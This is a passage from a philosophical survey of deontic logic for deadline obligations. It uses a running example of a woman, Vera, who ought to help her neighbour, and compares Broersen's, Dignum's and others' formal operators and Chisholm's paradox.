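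If Vera ought to mend the roof by Friday, it follows that she ought to mend the roof or move a piano by Friday, because if she does neither, she has not mended the roof. In general, O(ρ ≤ δ) implies O((ρ ∨ χ) ≤ δ). Meyer and colleagues list the version without deadlines, in which someone who ought to post a letter ought to post it or burn it, among the classic paradoxes of deontic logic. They consider it harmless, and in Vera's case it is, because moving the piano on Tuesday fulfils the weaker duty but leaves the duty to mend the roof in force.

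Deadlines behave the other way round. If Vera ought to help by Friday, she ought to help by any rainy Friday, so O(ρ ≤ δ) implies O(ρ ≤ (δ ∧ γ)). The condition δ ∧ γ is logically stronger than δ, but it is a more lenient deadline because it cannot arrive before δ and may never arrive. Broersen gave up this implication in 2006, in a version of the operator that counts only the first occurrence of the deadline. The first rainy Friday may come weeks after the first Friday, when nothing marks a violation any more.

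A duty to help by Wednesday does not imply a duty to help by Friday. If Vera does nothing all week, the first duty makes Viol true on Wednesday, but it does not guarantee that Viol is true on Friday, as the second duty would.

If Vera's duty O(help ≤ Friday) is true on Sunday evening, it remains true until she helps or Friday comes. The logic for autonomous vehicles in the previous section does not guarantee this. The 2004 duty can even outlast its deadline, because the truth condition applies to every moment at which δ is true. If δ is "it is Friday", which is true once a week, Vera is in violation every Friday until she helps.

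The duty ends once she has helped. On the Tuesday of h₁, O(help ≤ Friday) is false, because she can now reach Friday without helping again and without a violation. The operator therefore fails the test of a duty that outlasts one act, unless a further rule creates a new obligation.

Now suppose that Vera ought to mend the roof by Friday and also ought to drive her neighbour to the hospital by Friday. In standard deontic logic two obligations always combine into one, so Op and Oq give O(p ∧ q). For deadline obligations the inference fails:

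O(roof ≤ Friday) ∧ O(drive ≤ Friday) does not imply O((roof ∧ drive) ≤ Friday)

The formula on the right requires both to be true at the same moment, so Vera would have to mend the roof and drive to the hospital on the same day. But she fulfils both duties even if she mends the roof on Tuesday and drives on Thursday.

This failure reflects Vera's freedom to choose when to act. If the inference were valid, she would have to fulfil any two duties with the same deadline at the same time. According to a result Broersen gives for the 2006 version of the operator, two duties do combine if the deadline is the present moment. Vera then has no choice of time left and owes both things at once.

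The inference fails because mending and driving are acts that are over by the evening. If ρ were instead "the roof is sound" and χ were "the neighbour has seen a doctor", each would stay true once it became true, so both would be true on Thursday. The two duties combine when their results last in this way, although Vera is just as free to spread the work over the week.

### A deadline that never comes

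Let ⊥ stand for a statement that is never true. O(ρ ≤ ⊥) is then a duty whose deadline never arrives. It is true at every moment, for any ρ, because there is no mⱼ at which the condition could fail. Dignum and colleagues accept this result and call such an obligation void, explaining that the agent's compliance is never evaluated. They compare it with a well-known oddity of standard deontic logic, where everyone ought to bring about whatever is true by logic alone, such as that it either rains or does not.

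Broersen lists two less obvious void duties for the 2006 operator, and they are void in the 2004 version for the same reasons. One is a duty to do something no later than one does it. The other, O(ρ ≤ Viol), is a duty to act before one is in violation. Telling Vera that she may wait as long as she likes, provided she doesn't wait until it is wrong, describes the latitude of beneficence in this second way. As a deadline obligation, this advice has no content because it never makes anything wrong.

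Calling these duties void deals with the smoker's excuse but creates another problem. Suppose the rain that would ruin the shed never comes. Then O(help ≤ rain) is true, and Vera does nothing wrong by never helping. Under O F help, a history on which she never helps at least falls short of what she ought to do, even if nobody can say when. When the rain never comes, O(¬help ≤ rain) is also true, so O(help ≤ rain) gives her no more reason to help than to refuse.

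The formula ¬rain U help combines a safety property, that no rain falls before Vera helps, with a liveness property, that she eventually helps. O(help ≤ rain) keeps only the safety property. This makes every violation detectable, because nobody could ever detect a breach of the liveness property. Dropping the liveness property is reasonable for a contract, where the parties can be expected to name a date if they want one. For beneficence, however, whether Vera must eventually help is the point at issue, and most people would say that she owes her neighbour something even if the shed will never fall down.

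It may also be uncertain whether the rain will come. The obligation is then not void, because on some histories the rain arrives before Vera has helped, and she violates the obligation when it does. If she stays idle on a history where it never rains, she does no wrong, even though she took the same risk with her neighbour's house.

Dignum and colleagues set out two alternatives to calling such duties void. The first is to say that nobody can have an obligation whose deadline never occurs. The second is to say that the deadline is badly defined but that the agent is still not free to postpone the duty for ever, and must comply at some point, however far off. They write this second alternative as

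O(ρ ≤ ⊥) → A F ρ

This is the only option on which Vera has a duty to mend the shed roof, but the formula expresses it badly, as a guarantee that the agent will comply on every history, so nobody can breach it. Replacing A F ρ with O F ρ would make it a duty again, but that duty is the obligation to help eventually, with all its difficulties. *Meeting the Deadline* gives two definitions, and neither satisfies this option.

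### A duty created by helping

The 2004 operator also has a defect that its authors point out. If ρ is true now, then O(ρ ≤ δ) is true now, for every δ. Every history from this moment already contains ρ, so the deadline cannot arrive without it on any of them. If Vera is whistling on Monday, it follows that she ought to whistle by Friday. If she mends the roof out of kindness, when she has no duty to, the formula makes the repair something she owed. The same thing happens when ρ is still in the future but certain to occur before the deadline. This is a serious fault in a logic for beneficence because it removes the difference between giving help and owing it.

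Broersen later called this the problem of "settledness", long familiar in deontic logic, in which whatever is already inevitable counts as obligatory. The 2006 remedy adds the condition that the agent can still violate the obligation.

The 2004 paper offers a different remedy. Broersen and colleagues trace the problem to having defined the obligation only in terms of its violation, so they introduce a second special proposition for success, written here as Succ. In *Governing Governance*'s summary, the obligation is violated if the deadline comes before ρ, and fulfilled if ρ comes before the deadline or at the same time.

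An obligation defined by success alone is true when, on every history, Succ is true at the moment ρ first happens, provided δ has not been true before then. The whistling then creates no duty, because it fulfils nothing and so Succ is false on Monday. But this operator has the opposite defect, because the obligation is trivially true if ρ does not happen by the deadline on any history. Suppose Vera has no obligation to bake, and Friday has come without her baking a cake. By this definition she ought to bake a cake by Friday, because she has not done so.

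The combined definition requires Viol to be true whenever the deadline arrives without ρ, and Succ to be true whenever ρ comes in time. Evaluated on Sunday evening in the five-day example, it requires Succ on the Monday of h₁, the Tuesday of h₂, the Wednesday of h₃, the Thursday of h₄ and the Friday of h₅, and Viol on the Friday of h₆. This removes both defects from the example. If Vera has no duty but helps on Monday, Succ is false, so the obligation is false. If she has no duty and does nothing all week, Viol is false on Friday, so the obligation is again false.

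The repair is incomplete, since Viol can still be true on an idle day. All of Vera's duties also share a single proposition, Succ. If she returns a library book on time on the Monday when she happens to whistle, Succ is true because of the book, and the whistling may again count as something she owed.

Under the combined definition, O(help ≤ ⊥), where the deadline never comes, is no longer automatically true. It now requires that Vera's help, if she gives it, counts as a success. In the case of the shed, she can therefore fulfil the duty by mending the roof but cannot breach it by leaving the roof alone, which fits a good deed better than a duty.

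### Violations only after failure

*Meeting the Deadline* takes another route. Dignum and colleagues keep Viol as the only special proposition but connect it with failure in both directions, so that there is a violation if, and only if, the agent misses the deadline. On every history, their second definition requires that

- δ becomes true at some moment, and there is no violation before it first does;
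- either the agent sees to ρ before δ, and there is never a violation afterwards, or the agent does not, and Viol is true from the deadline onwards.

This definition ensures that Vera can choose when to help, which the 2004 operator only left possible. Viol must be false on every idle day in h₂ to h₅, and in h₆ it becomes true on Friday. Of the definitions discussed so far, this one comes closest to passing the first two tests without outside assumptions.

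An obligation exists only when the deadline is sure to come. The definition also makes success and failure permanent. Once Vera has mended the roof, Viol can never be true of her, whatever she neglects later. If she misses the Friday deadline, Viol remains true for ever, even if she spends the next month making up for it. Dignum and colleagues admit that this conflicts with ordinary practice, in which people can redeem a violation.

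The phrase "sees to ρ" marks another difference, since in the 2004 formula it does not matter who brings ρ about. Dignum and colleagues give the example of someone who ought to write the introduction to a paper but doesn't, until a co-author loses patience and writes it. If obligations are personal, this should not count as compliance, so they add an operator for what a particular agent achieves. Suppose the neighbour's cousin mends the roof on Wednesday. If ρ is "the roof is mended", then on the impersonal reading Vera has complied, though she did none of the work. On the personal reading she is in breach on Friday, though the roof no longer needs mending. Neither verdict seems right for a duty that exists because somebody needs help. It would be more natural to say that Vera's duty ended on Wednesday, neither fulfilled nor broken.

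In this version, seeing to something also takes one step of time. If the deadline is already true, the agent can no longer meet it, even if ρ is also true. By contrast, the 2004 operator lets Vera comply by helping at the moment of the deadline. In an emergency, the personal version therefore needs a deadline at least one step away.

### The rent for May and June

A tenant who pays the rent for May still has to pay for June. Mellema and Dignum (2022), in *Linking sanctions to norms in practice*, object that the definition in *Meeting the Deadline* cannot express this, because it excludes any later violation once the tenant has paid. They are interested in social simulations, computer models in which many agents respond to one another's behaviour, including breaches of norms. They replace the single proposition Viol with an operator that records which agent violated which norm, when the violation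 occurred, and from what time it counted, so that other norms can refer to a particular violation. In their example, someone who drops litter in a plaza ought to pick it up before leaving, and has to pay a fine if they don't.

In this system, an agent ought to do φ before δ when, in every history, the deadline δ arrives at some later moment, no new violation of the norm occurs before then, and a violation occurs at δ if the agent has not done φ by then.

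The first condition removes void obligations. If the rain never comes, Vera has no duty to mend the shed roof before it, whereas the 2004 operator gave her an empty one. But a single history on which it stays dry for ever also makes the obligation false, so Vera may ignore the roof even if rain is almost certain. Similarly, in the plaza example, if there is a history on which the person who dropped the litter never leaves, the definition gives him no obligation to pick it up before leaving. A calendar date avoids this problem because it arrives on every history.

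The second condition rules out having obligations with two different deadlines at once under the same norm. For example, a tenant has no obligation to pay June's rent until he has paid May's or the May deadline has passed. Until then, there is a history on which he misses the May payment, which would be a new violation before the June deadline. Mellema and Dignum, who give this example, accept that their logic can therefore represent only obligations that are currently "relevant".

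Suppose Vera has a duty to help her neighbour once a week. On Monday she ought to help by this Friday, but she does not yet have an obligation to help by next Friday. If she knows she will be away next week, she has no obligation for that week to plan around, and by the time she acquires one she may be unable to fulfil it. She could treat each week's duty as a separate norm with its own label, so that the two deadlines do not interfere. She would then have a list of dated duties instead of one continuing duty to help.

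The system does allow Vera to help in advance. It determines whether an agent has missed a repeated deadline by comparing the number of deadlines that have passed with the number of times the agent has acted. In one of Mellema and Dignum's examples, an agent acts once, passes two deadlines, and is in violation at the second. If the agent had acted twice before the first deadline, there would have been no violation at either. Vera could therefore help on Monday and Tuesday of this week and do nothing next week. This suits rent, because a tenant who pays for two months in May owes nothing in June. It suits help less well, because a neighbour may have a new need in the second week, such as a leaking roof, that help in the first week could not have met.

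## Going to a neighbour's aid before it is too late: Broersen's analysis of 2006

Vera's duty to help her neighbour has no set date, unlike the rent due under a lease. In his 2006 paper, Broersen applies a deadline operator to this kind of duty, which he takes from a puzzle Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. He supplies the deadline himself, as a condition he calls "too late".

### Chisholm's neighbours

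The puzzle consists of four sentences about one man:

1. He ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He doesn't go.

All four could easily be true together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* gives what it considers the most natural translation into standard deontic logic:

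1. O go
2. O(go → tell)
3. ¬go → O ¬tell
4. ¬go

The first two formulas imply that he ought to tell them, and the last two imply that he ought not to. Standard deontic logic has an axiom that rules out such conflicts, so the formulas contradict one another although the sentences do not.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* considers the obvious repairs. We could write the second sentence as go → O tell, but this follows from the fourth, since in logic an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false. We could write the third as O(¬go → ¬tell), but this follows from the first. Each repair makes one sentence redundant, whereas in the story each adds something. Dropping the axiom is worse, because in this family of logics a single conflict makes everything both obligatory and forbidden. Loewer and Belzer report in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*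 that many concluded from the puzzle that logicians need a separate two-place operator for "q ought to be the case given p".

Adding dates solves some puzzles of this type. If you promise on Monday to help a friend on Friday and don't, you ought to apologise on Saturday. By then it is too late to keep the promise, so the duty to apologise can begin after the duty to help has ended. Chisholm's case is harder because the man would tell his neighbours he is coming before he goes. By the time he has failed to go, he has already told them or kept quiet. Broersen therefore wants all four sentences to be true now, while the man is still deciding, with the obligations concerning what he does later.

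### What Vera can make sure of

The branching-time formula E F help means that Vera helps on some history, but not that she can bring this about. If the only ladder belongs to the neighbour's cousin, who may refuse to lend it, E F help is true even though Vera cannot ensure that she helps.

*Alternating-time temporal logic*, which Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman published in 1997, can express the difference. At each moment every agent makes a choice, and the choices together determine the next moment. (We can treat the weather as one of the agents.) A *strategy* lays down what an agent will choose at every moment that might arise. The formula

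⟨⟨Vera⟩⟩ F help

is true when Vera has a strategy that leads to her helping, whatever the others do. With the cousin's ladder it is false, but ⟨⟨Vera, cousin⟩⟩ F help is true.

Broersen uses this idea to define O(ρ ≤ δ : ξ), which means that an agent ought to achieve ρ no later than δ, on pain of ξ. Here ξ is some condition that is bad for the agent. The obligation is true when the agent has no strategy that ensures all of the following:

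- δ occurs at some moment;
- ρ has not occurred by the first moment at which δ does;
- ξ is false at that moment.

In other words, she has no sure way of reaching the deadline without either doing the task or incurring a penalty. Broersen's example is a Dutch traffic rule that requires drivers to signal before they turn off. Here ρ is signalling, δ is turning off, and ξ is being liable to a fine. Because each obligation has its own ξ, an agent who cannot fulfil all her obligations can compare the penalties, which was not possible with the single proposition Viol.

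In one respect the definition is weaker than the 2004 one, which required a violation on every history where the deadline passed with ρ undone. The new definition requires only that the agent cannot be certain of avoiding a violation. Let ξ be "the house is in ruins", and suppose there is an even chance of rain on Friday night. Vera cannot ensure that the house survives without her help, so she ought to help by Friday, which seems right. But if she does nothing all week and it stays dry, ξ never becomes true, so there is no moment of violation. To rule out endless postponement, ξ has to follow every missed deadline, as Broersen assumes when he explains the operator informally.

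### A deadline that Vera can avoid

Suppose someone tells Vera to help her neighbour before her next holiday. She can comply by helping or by never taking a holiday. Broersen points out that any obligation of the form O(ρ ≤ δ : ξ) can be read in these two ways, as a duty to do ρ before δ or as a duty to prevent δ until ρ has been done. This is harmless when drivers must signal before turning off the road, since a driver who never turns off has no reason to signal. It is more of a problem for Vera's neighbour, who could wait for ever for help if Vera never takes a holiday.

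For this reason Broersen calls such formulas *temporal order obligations*. They become deadline obligations only if the agent cannot avoid δ for ever:

¬⟨⟨Vera⟩⟩ G ¬δ

If Vera's employer shuts the factory every August and sends everyone on holiday, her next holiday is a real deadline for her, but not for Vera and her employer acting together, because they could agree to cancel it.

In Mellema and Dignum's system, Vera has no obligation to help before a holiday that she might never take. Under Broersen's operator, she still must not go on holiday until she has helped.

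Even if Vera cannot prevent δ, it may not occur. For example, it might never rain. None of her strategies then ensures that the deadline arrives, so none ensures all three of the conditions above, and O(ρ ≤ rain : ξ) is true for every ρ. It follows that Vera ought to help before it rains, but also that she ought to whistle before it rains. Broersen admits that this is counterintuitive.

A fixed date avoids both problems. Broersen writes D(δ, n) to mean that on every history, whatever anyone does, δ is false at m₀, …, mₙ₋₁, true at mₙ, and false at every later moment. Counting from Sunday evening, a Friday deadline is D(Friday, 5). His printed formula requires both δ and G ¬δ to be true at mₙ, which is impossible because his G includes the present moment. Replacing G ¬δ with X G ¬δ gives the intended meaning.

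### Able to comply and able to fail

Broersen offers two variants of the operator that take account of what the agent can do. The first adds the principle that "ought implies can", which he credits to Kant:

⟨⟨Vera⟩⟩(¬δ U ρ)

This requires that Vera has a strategy to achieve ρ before δ. If the cousin might refuse all week to lend the ladder, Vera has no duty to mend the roof.

The second is the *deliberate* version, written Oᵈ here, which requires that the agent is able to fail. It uses ⊥, the statement that is never true, in place of the penalty:

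Oᵈ(ρ ≤ δ : ξ) = O(ρ ≤ δ : ξ) ∧ ¬O(ρ ≤ δ : ⊥)

The formula O(ρ ≤ δ : ⊥) is true when the agent has no strategy that ensures she reaches δ without ρ, even if she is willing to accept a penalty. To solve the problem of settledness, Broersen's deliberate version of the obligation requires this formula to be false. Vera has an obligation to help by Friday only if she can make sure that Friday comes and the roof still has a hole in it.

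The deliberate version also removes the obligation to whistle before the rain, because Vera cannot make sure it rains. Unfortunately, it removes the obligation to help before the rain for the same reason. Mellema and Dignum's system has the same defect. The following table compares four possible deadlines.

| Deadline δ | Can Vera prevent it for ever? | Can she have a deliberate obligation to help by δ? | Can she avoid a breach without ever helping? |
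|---|---|---|---|
| her next holiday | yes | yes | yes, by taking no holiday |
| rain that may never fall | no | no | yes, as she has no duty |
| a storm sure to come on an unknown day | no | yes | no, if a penalty always follows |
| Friday | no | yes | no, if a penalty always follows |

### The scenario in four formulas

Broersen translates Chisholm's sentences as follows, with A again meaning "on every history":

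1. Oᵈ(help ≤ too late : ξ) ∧ D(too late, n)
2. Oᵈ(tell ≤ help : ζ)
3. A(¬help U too late) → Oᵈ(¬tell ⇝ too late : η)
4. A(¬help U too late)

The first formula means that the man ought to help no later than "too late", which comes after exactly n steps. Chisholm's sentence contains no deadline, and Broersen anticipates the objection that he is adding one. He replies that the sentence can be understood as an obligation to achieve something only if it has a deadline.

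In the second formula, helping is the deadline for telling. The man controls this deadline as much as Vera controls her holidays, and if he never goes, he never breaches the obligation to tell. This way of avoiding a breach is welcome here, since nobody expects a man who stays at home to announce a visit.

The third formula contains a *maintenance obligation*, written O(φ ⇝ ψ : η), which requires the agent to keep φ true until ψ occurs. Broersen defines it as O(ψ ≤ ¬φ : η), so the obligation here amounts to O(too late ≤ tell : η). If the man tells his neighbours that he is coming before it is too late to come, he incurs the penalty η. He has this obligation only if there is no history on which he helps in time.

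The fourth formula excludes every history on which the man goes in time, so it is stronger than Chisholm's sentence, which says only that he doesn't go. Broersen acknowledges that this is not the most intuitive reading. If the first formula included "ought implies can", the fourth would contradict it. Broersen would prefer to treat the fourth sentence as an intention, since one should always leave open the possibility that the man will help, but he leaves this for future research.

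Another oddity is that the four formulas can be true together only if "too late" is an appointed time after which the man can still help. The second obligation is deliberate, so he must have a strategy that ensures he helps without telling anyone first, but the fourth formula excludes any help up to and including that time.

### To tell or to keep quiet

From the first two formulas Broersen derives an obligation to tell:

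O(tell ≤ too late : ξ ∨ ζ)

The man has to tell before he helps and help before it is too late, so he has to tell before it is too late. The last two formulas imply that he must not tell before it is too late, on pain of η. These obligations conflict, so he has to choose which penalty to risk. They do not contradict each other, because each only means that under certain conditions he cannot be sure of escaping a penalty.

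According to Broersen, the fourth formula settles the choice. Since the man is not going to help, he will incur ξ whether he tells or not. Telling would only add η, so he should keep quiet. This conclusion agrees with Chisholm's third sentence and requires no separate rule for ranking the obligations.

The derivation of the obligation to tell is flawed because it relies on a principle for chaining deliberate obligations that fails in some cases. Suppose the man helps on Tuesday without telling anyone, "too late" is Friday, and ζ means that the neighbours are startled by his arrival. They are startled on Tuesday but not on Friday, so ζ is false on Friday. Since he has helped, ξ is also false on Friday. He has reached the deadline without telling anyone, and neither penalty is in force, so the derived obligation is false although both original obligations are true. The principle would need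 ζ to last until the deadline.

In Chisholm's scenario the obligation to tell holds anyway, because the man isn't going to help and cannot ensure that he escapes ξ. But for the same reason he is obliged to whistle before it is too late, with ξ ∨ ζ as the penalty. The obligation to tell is one of countless obligations that hold only because he is already heading for a penalty. This is a better reason to disregard it than the derivation suggests.

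The resolution would be less secure if the fourth sentence expressed an intention, as Broersen would prefer. A man who only intends to stay at home can change his mind, tell his neighbours that he is coming, and go, which would avoid all three penalties. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar objection to José Carmo and Andrew Jones, whose theory lets a decision to break a promise change what a person actually ought to do. People could get rid of their obligations too easily if they only had to intend not to fulfil them. Until it is settled that the man won't go, he still ought to tell his neighbours that he is coming, and go.

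### Who decides when it is too late?

If n is 5, Vera has the same five days under the first formula as under an explicit Friday deadline. Broersen does not say how to find n. He thinks we can safely assume that some such number plays a role in how we understand the sentence, even though we cannot tell its value from the words.

If a duty to achieve something must be open to violation, Vera's duty must have a point at which she could violate it. His argument does not show that this point is a definite number of days away, or that it is the same on every history.

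It is most natural to set n by the neighbour's need, which also gives the right result in an emergency. But needs change, and D(too late, n) does not allow for this. If the storm could arrive on either Wednesday or Friday, no value of n makes the formula true, because n has to be the same on every history. The shed is a different problem, because the need in that case does not set a date.

Vera could set the date herself. If she can later change it, she has the same control over the deadline as she had over her holidays. A promise to come by Friday prevents this, at least if only the neighbour can release her from it. But she can also postpone making the promise, so we would have to ask by when she ought to make it.

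The third possibility is a convention, like the three weeks a library allows for a loan. A convention could set a date even for the shed, and neither Vera nor her neighbour could change it alone. But the date would not depend on how urgent the need was, and few places have a recognised limit on how long a neighbour may wait for help with a shed. So there may be no n for the shed until Vera and her neighbour agree on a day.

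Vera's duty may not need a known date. Broersen's operator looks only for the first moment at which δ occurs, so it can handle a storm that is sure to come on some unknown day. If she does nothing and a penalty always follows, she is in breach on whichever day the storm arrives. (If only finitely many things can happen next at any moment, such a storm also has a latest possible day. Otherwise one could piece together an endless history on which it never came, and it would not be sure to come.)

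Vera's freedom to wait is less useful, though, if she does not know when the storm will come. Suppose it will arrive without warning between Wednesday and Friday, and help on the day itself still counts. Even if it comes on Friday, so that she was free to wait until then, she could have been certain of doing her duty only by helping no later than Wednesday. If the storm could come on any day from Monday, she can be certain only by helping on Monday.

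### Work that takes several days

So far, each act of help has fitted into a single day. Suppose instead that the roof takes three days to mend, and let ρ be "the roof is finished". To finish by Friday, Vera has to start on Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday. If the job took five days, she would have to start on Monday. In general, a job of k days with a deadline on day n has to start no later than day n − k + 1. With the same deadline, a longer job leaves her less choice about when to start.

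Broersen's operators do not identify when Vera loses her chance. If she hasn't started by Wednesday night, she no longer has a strategy for finishing in time. Under the version with "ought implies can", her obligation disappears on Thursday morning, although she still faces the penalty on Friday. Under the deliberate version, it lasts until Friday, although she can no longer fulfil it.

One alternative is to attach the obligation to an interval, since people usually intend norms to hold over a period. Vera would then have to fit three days of work between Monday and Friday and, as in continuous time, she could be in breach before the deadline. Such a logic would also need a way to describe half-finished work. If Vera starts on Tuesday and gives up on Thursday, ρ is false, as it would be if she had stayed at home all week. The neighbour may be no better off when the rain comes, but recording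 that Vera did nothing would be misleading.

### Seeing to it that help comes

Philosophers have also developed logics around the phrase "sees to it that", which they shorten to *stit*. The formula [Vera] p means that Vera's present choice guarantees p, whatever the other agents do. Obligations in these logics are personal, as in *Meeting the Deadline*.

van Berkel and Lyon (2019), in *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic*, combine an operator for "ought to see to it that" with operators for "always" and "eventually" in the future and the past. Their language has no "next" or "until", so it cannot count n days to a deadline. At each moment, some of the choices open to an agent are ideal, and she ought to see to whatever all the ideal choices guarantee. "Ought implies can" is an axiom, which means that she can have an obligation only if one of her present choices guarantees the result.

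This has the awkward consequence that a duty to do something eventually can become a duty to do it now. Suppose Vera ought to see to it that she eventually helps. On Monday she can go round to the neighbour's or stay at home. Staying at home doesn't guarantee that she will ever help, because she could also stay at home on every later day. Only going round guarantees it, so staying at home cannot be an ideal choice, and she has a duty to help on Monday. The same happens if she ought to see to it that she helps by Friday. Broersen's operator avoids this because a strategy includes later choices, and "stay at home on Monday and go round on Tuesday" is a strategy that ensures she helps.

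Rong and Ding add the missing operators in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (2025). They suggest using several "next" operators for a fixed date. With these we can write a Friday duty that leaves Vera free to wait, evaluated on Monday and with "O help" short for "Vera ought to see to it that she helps":

X X X X (hole → O help)

If the roof still has a hole on Friday, Vera ought to mend it that day. Under this formula, she has no obligation on the earlier days, and none on Friday if she has already mended the roof. The formula represents a deadline duty as an immediate duty that begins on the last possible day, and only if the work is still undone.

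For a promise with no specific date, Rong and Ding propose F O help, which means that a day will come on which Vera ought to help. If she doesn't help on that day, she is in breach. But she can't choose the day under this formula, and it doesn't imply that helping earlier would remove the obligation. Rong and Ding acknowledge that their logic contains no principles about how duties persist or lapse.

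Another of their examples is a loan with no repayment date, on which the borrower has to pay interest every year until she repays the principal:

(O pay-interest) U repaid

Since "until" requires its second condition to occur, this formula implies that she will repay the loan. If she pays interest for ever, the formula is false, but she never breaks an obligation to repay. A rule that Vera ought to visit her neighbour every week until she mends the shed would have the same defect, because it would imply that she will mend the shed but not that she ought to.

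Rong and Ding's models also need not contain every history that the agents' choices seem to allow. In the shed example, a model can leave Vera free to stay at home on any given day but omit h∞, the history on which she stays at home every day. "Vera eventually helps" is then true on every remaining history. This omission has the same drawback as the fairness assumption for the bank's loans.

The logic is more useful for describing how a duty comes to have a date. Rong and Ding use it to express legal powers. For example, someone who receives an offer for a phone can accept it and thereby create two obligations, one to pay and one to hand over the phone. Vera has a similar power over her own obligations. If she promises on Sunday to mend the shed by Friday, then from Monday the formula with the four "next" operators is true of the shed as well.

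## Unmet duties carried forward: debts, lapses and compensation

Suppose Vera ought to mend her neighbour's roof by Friday and does nothing on Monday. One would expect her to have the same duty on Tuesday, with one day less to fulfil it. A logic that combines obligation with time does not automatically guarantee this. If she still hasn't mended the roof by Friday night, there is a further question of whether she must mend it late, owes her neighbour something else, or owes nothing more.

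### One day less each morning

Broersen and Brunel (2008), in *What I Fail to Do Today, I Have to Do Tomorrow*, study what they call the *propagation property*: a duty about the future stays in force as long as the agent has not fulfilled it. For a duty with a time limit, this works as a countdown. Let F≤k p mean that p is true today or within the next k days, so that F≤0 p is simply p. Then, for any k of at least 1,

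(O F≤k help ∧ ¬help) → X O F≤k−1 help

If Vera ought to help within k days and doesn't help today, then tomorrow she ought to help within k − 1 days. In the five-day example, k is 4 on Monday. If she continues not to help, k falls by 1 each day and reaches 0 on Friday. O F≤0 help is the same as O help, so on Friday she has to help that day. On the earlier days O help was false, so she could wait. If the rain is due on Monday night, k is 0 from the start and she has to help on Monday.

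Broersen and Brunel start from the *product* of a temporal and a deontic logic, which can be pictured as a grid with a row for each history and a column for each day. The temporal operators range over the days in a row. The operator O ranges over the ideal histories in a column, so on any day Vera ought to do whatever is true that day on all of them. In a plain product, the same histories are ideal in every column, so Vera can lose a duty because she has already fulfilled it on some other history. Let the ideal histories be h₁ to h₅. Vera helps by Friday on all of them, so O F≤4 help is true on Monday. If she does nothing that day, h₁ still counts as ideal on Tuesday. But on h₁ she helped on Monday and does nothing afterwards, so she does not help between Tuesday and Friday on every ideal history, and O F≤3 help is false on Tuesday.

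In a shorter 2007 paper, Broersen and Brunel propose counting only the ideal histories that have the same past as the actual one. The table applies this to a week in which Vera stays idle.

| Morning | Ideal in the plain product | Ideal and sharing Vera's past | Her duty under the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | h₁ to h₅ | h₁ to h₅ | help within 4 days |
| Tuesday | h₁ to h₅ | h₂ to h₅ | help within 3 days |
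| Wednesday | h₁ to h₅ | h₃ to h₅ | help within 2 days |
| Thursday | h₁ to h₅ | h₄ and h₅ | help within 1 day |
| Friday | h₁ to h₅ | h₅ | help today |
| Saturday | h₁ to h₅ | none | depends on the next-best histories |

By Saturday Vera is no longer on any ideal history. According to Broersen and Brunel, duties carry forward from any moment at which the agent violates no duty about the present, and after a violation of such a duty "the deontic realm switches to a lower level of ideality". The next-best histories might be those on which Vera gives her neighbour a bed for the night, but the modeller has to decide this.

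The condition covers all duties about the present, including those unrelated to the roof. Suppose Vera also has to return a library book on Tuesday and forgets. She returned it in every ideal history, so on Wednesday none of them shares her past, and nothing guarantees that she still ought to mend the roof by Friday. A sensible model would keep that duty in the next-best histories, but the condition does not require it.

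The logic for autonomous vehicles has a similar gap. *Algorithmic Ethics* shows that an obligation to make something true at the next moment doesn't imply that the agent ought to make it true when that moment comes. The study does establish some patterns in how obligations carry forward. Some of these hold only in certain models, and the others assume that the agent acts optimally, so they are of little use for someone who is neglecting her duties.

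Without a k, propagation takes the form

(O F help ∧ ¬help) → X O F help

and Vera's duty on Tuesday is exactly what it was on Monday. With the shed, every idle day still leaves infinitely many ideal histories, so on no morning ought she to help that day, and she never violates a duty about the present. Propagation is still an improvement on a logic in which she might have no duty at all by Tuesday, because her neighbour can always say truthfully that Vera still has to help. But the duty is no more pressing after ten years than it was on the first day.

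Balbiani joined Broersen and Brunel on *Decision Procedures for a Deontic Logic Modeling Temporal Inheritance of Obligations*, which looks for algorithms to settle questions in logics of this kind. The interest is partly practical, since people who verify security policies need to know what happens to requirements about the future that are still unmet.

Similar countdowns exist in purely temporal logic. In *A Simple Obligation to Metric Interval Temporal Logic* (2026), an "obligation" is only a bookkeeping entry for something that must still happen. It contains a formula, the entry's age and a guess at the time left to wait. The age rises and the waiting time falls as time passes, and once the waiting time reaches zero, no more time can pass until the event occurs. Vera's k instead counts the days to the last permissible day, regardless of when she actually helps. When k reaches zero, Friday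 still ends whether or not she has helped, which makes it possible for her to breach the duty.

### In debt but not in breach

One can also record an unmet duty as a debt. Hughes and Royakkers (2008) study norms such as "do this someday" in *Don't Ever Do That! Long-term Duties in PDeL*. Their main example is a loan with no repayment date.

PDeL is John-Jules Meyer's version of dynamic logic with a proposition, Viol, for violation. The formula [α] p means that p holds after the action α. An agent must not do α now if [α] Viol is true, and ought to do α now if doing anything else leads to Viol. An immediate obligation to do something is therefore an immediate ban on doing anything else, so one can define either in terms of the other.

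A long-term ban is easy to add. Let "any" stand for any finite course of action, including none at all. Then

never(α) = [any; α] Viol

means that whatever the agent does first, doing α after that leads to a violation. It is tempting to define "someday" as before, as a ban on ever doing anything else. But then Vera would have to help now, and again at the next step, and at every step after that. As Hughes and Royakkers point out, she could never discharge such a duty, although it may suit perpetual duties such as honouring one's parents.

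The attempt fails because of the difference between safety and liveness, which Hughes and Royakkers express in terms borrowed from learning theory. An observer can become certain that someone has violated a long-term ban or fulfilled a long-term obligation, but not that they never will. Therefore, no arrangement of Viol along the way can express a long-term obligation.

They therefore introduce a second proposition, I, for *indebtedness*, which is true when the agent has some unfulfilled obligation:

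someday(α) = [without α] I

"Without α" covers every finite course of action that does not include α. Vera ought to help someday if she is still in debt after every course of action that does not include helping. Helping is then necessary for clearing the debt, but it may not be sufficient. For example, a borrower who has to raise money before he can repay Paul is still in debt once he has raised it. Similarly, Vera may still be in debt after helping once, so her duty can continue after a single act. The definition does not determine when this happens.

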